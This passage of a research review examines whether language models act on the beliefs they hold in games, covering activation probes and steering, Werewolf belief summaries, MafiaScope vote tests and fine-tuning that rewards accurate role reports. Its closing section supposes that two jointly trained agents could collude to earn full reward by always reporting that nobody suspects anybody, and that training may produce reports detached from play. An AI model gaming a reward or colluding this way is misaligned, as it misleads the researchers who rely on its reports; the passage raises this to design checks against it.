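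The belief decoded in this test is also simple, since the opponent's past moves are a good guide to how often they play A. A linear predictor given only the payoffs and the history was almost as accurate as the probe. The test therefore shows that Llama had information it could have used to play better, but this may have been little more than a record of past moves.

#### Changing the beliefs

The researchers then tried to change the models' actions by changing their beliefs. In the two-choice games, they used the probe's weights to push the activations towards a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of trials, this brought the model's choices closer to those it made when the opponent really played that way. Chance would give 50%, and gpt-oss did no better than that in poker. The limited effect could mean that the models make little use of their beliefs, or that the probe found a different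 pattern from the one they use. Sobotka and colleagues accept both possibilities, and argue that in either case the model fails to use accurate information available to it.

Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices much more and reduced the preference for A, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs.

Models also sometimes played well without an accurate belief. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the opponent's type from two tables of payoffs. The type was hardest to decode in this version, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It may have responded directly to the history without working out the type.

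Newer models have a smaller gap between belief and action, at least in simple games. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, would have gained by following its own private answers in only 8.5% of games with two choices, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, mostly lost the preference for particular letters, but the researchers did not publish the payoff comparison for them.

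### People do not always follow their beliefs

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker found a large gap between people's stated beliefs and their actions. In "Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games" (2008), they had participants play 14 games with three actions per player and say how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. On average, participants failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with the two-thirds expected if they had chosen at random.

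Participants seemed to think more about the opponent's incentives when they stated a belief than when they chose an action. Private questions may likewise lead a language model to reason more about those incentives than it does when choosing an action.

The result seems to conflict with Schotter and Trevino's conclusion that people generally act on the beliefs they report. This may be partly because Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's participants played each game once, without the feedback that lets players in repeated games learn what to expect. Nobody concludes from such inconsistencies that people lack theory of mind, so a gap between beliefs and actions cannot by itself show that a model lacks it.

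### Giving players a list of suspects

If models struggle to use beliefs they never put into words, writing beliefs into the prompt might improve their play. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* tests this in nine-player Werewolf with a DeepSeek model. Each player's prompt includes a summary of beliefs, such as the top suspects, that a rule-based tracker derives only from what that player has seen.

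The researchers ran 200 pairs of games from matching starting conditions, including the summaries in only one game of each pair. The village won 20.5% of games without the summaries and 39.0% with them. In 58 pairs the village won only the game with summaries, and in 21 it won only the game without them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

But players chose the summary's top suspect in only 21% of the relevant decisions. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes the werewolves, who had good reason to ignore summaries that mostly named their own partners. The figure was 37% when only the village side received summaries and 9% when only the werewolves did. A low figure also doesn't necessarily indicate a gap between belief and action, because the summaries gave the tracking program's beliefs, and a player that disagreed with them may have been acting on its own beliefs.

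The researchers also tried telling players more firmly to follow the summaries. Agreement rose only from 25% to 28% over 80 games per version, and the village won slightly less often, a difference well within chance. Since the instruction hardly changed what players did, the result is weak evidence about what would happen if they followed the summaries.

#### Was it the information?

The village won 25% of 150 games in which only its own side had summaries, and 31% of 150 in which only the werewolves had them. The researchers point out that one would expect the reverse if the summaries worked by helping their readers find werewolves. The difference between 25% and 31% could easily be chance. But the village also won more often when only the werewolves had summaries than when nobody did (31% compared with 20.5%), and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. One possible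 reason is that a werewolf whose prompt lists its partner as a top suspect sometimes votes against the partner.

The Witch, a villager who can poison one player, also behaved differently with summaries. Witches used poison in 29 of the 200 games without summaries and in 11 games with them. The number of times they poisoned somebody on their own side fell from 22 to 4, while the number of werewolves they poisoned stayed at seven. The summaries made the Witches more cautious, but a prompt full of uncertain probabilities might do that whatever the probabilities were.

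One of two missing controls that would help settle this is a set of games with shuffled summaries. A win rate near 39% in those games would rule out the information in the summaries as the cause. A rate near 20% would suggest that the information was the cause, although shuffled summaries could also lower the win rate by misleading players who trusted them.

The other missing control is a prompt written for play without summaries. In the games without summaries, the researchers kept a prompt designed around beliefs and removed only the beliefs themselves. If references to the missing information confused the players, the 20.5% figure would be too low and the improvement would look larger than it was. The researchers name both controls as future work and describe the higher win rate only as an association.

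### Do votes follow suspicion?

MafiaScope measures the players' own beliefs, and their votes match those beliefs much more closely. In 30 Russian-language games, Karpov and colleagues compared the votes of players on the village's side with the suspicion rankings those players had given privately just before voting. The players voted for their top suspect 176 times out of 204, or 86%. Random voting would have produced about 48 matches.

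Rankings and votes could also agree because a player follows the crowd. The voting is public, and the engine asks for new rankings after each vote. If Ben hears three people vote for Carl, he may move Carl to the top of his ranking and then vote for him, so the earlier votes explain both his ranking and his vote. Comparing each vote with the ranking taken before anyone had voted would be a better test. Asking whom a player suspects is also close to asking whom they would vote for. A role report is more independent of the vote, as Bailey's conflicting answers about Gray showed.

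Gray's own vote in that game shows a belief–action gap. Just before voting, Gray reported privately that Logan was Mafia, which was true, and that Bailey was a Villager. Gray then voted for Bailey.

To see how much such decisions matter, Karpov and colleagues returned to 11 saved votes and replaced the voter's statement. For each vote, the model wrote 500 alternative statements, and the researchers picked 19 that differed widely in wording and target. They then continued the game once from each alternative and once from the original. The Mafia won all 11 games continued from the original statements.

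| Type of decision | Decisions | Continued games | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for an innocent player after naming at least one Mafia member in private | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Voted for an innocent player after naming no Mafia member in private | 5 | 100 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 3 | 60 | 17 |

If the players in the first row lost because they ignored a correct belief, changing their votes should have rescued a larger share of their games than in the second row. The village won at similarly low rates in both rows (5% and 6%), but three decisions are too few to rule out a difference, and many of the alternatives may have been votes for other innocent players. The statement's wording also changed along with the vote, and each alternative had only one continuation, so a win could have come from the new vote, the new wording or luck later in the game.

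A more direct test would keep Gray's statement as close as possible to the original, change the vote from Bailey to Logan, and continue both versions many times. The difference in the village's win rate would measure how much that gap between belief and action hurt the village's chance of winning. The difference might be zero here, because five players had voted for Gray and one vote could not change the result.

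### Rewarding accurate reports

Developers can also train a model to form better beliefs. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement fine-tuning on small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely.

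They first rewarded a model only when its side won. This worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A win depends on many statements and votes by several players, so it is hard to tell from the reward which of the model's own decisions were good.

Next, they gave models part of a game's transcript and rewarded them for identifying the hidden roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Other models improved less in Avalon. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 62% to 70%. The Avalon scores need a baseline too, because most players are Good. In a five-player game with two Evil players, a model that called everyone Good would score 60%.

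Training helped Qwen2.5-7B more when the model had more evidence. In Werewolf, training raised its F1 score for identifying the wolves from 0.42 to 0.53 when tested after one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 when tested after three. Before training, its answers became less accurate as the game went on. A model that had only learned the base rate or the right answer format would be unlikely to show this pattern.

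Zhang and colleagues also report that play improved when they trained whole teams to both read and influence other players. Because this training rewarded both skills, the improvement does not show that the models were acting on better beliefs.

#### Are trained reports still independent measurements?

Rewarding accurate reports might teach the model playing Ann to tell the truth when questioned privately, even while she lies in public. The method resembles paying people for accurate forecasts.

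But the reward applies only to the private answers. Suppose Ben names a Mafia member in 40% of his private answers and 40% of his votes. After training, he does so in 70% of his private answers but still in 40% of his votes. A researcher would find a new belief–action gap, although Ben plays exactly as before. He may have learned to analyse the transcript when asked, but not when he votes. His private answers would then predict the true roles well but be a poor measure of the beliefs behind his play.

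Questions about second-order beliefs carry a further risk, because the correct answer when Ben is asked "Does Fay suspect you?" is whatever Fay reports. If a developer trained Ben and Fay together and rewarded them when their answers matched, both could get the full reward by always answering that nobody suspects anybody.

A researcher could check for these problems with measures that the training did not reward, such as the player's votes in complete games. The researcher could also ask a related private question, worded differently from anything in the training, such as which player Ben would trust with a secret. A third check is to give two copies of Ben different evidence about Dina and see whether his report and his vote change together. If training improves his reports but his vote responds to the evidence no more than before, the model has learned reporting as a skill separate from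 voting.
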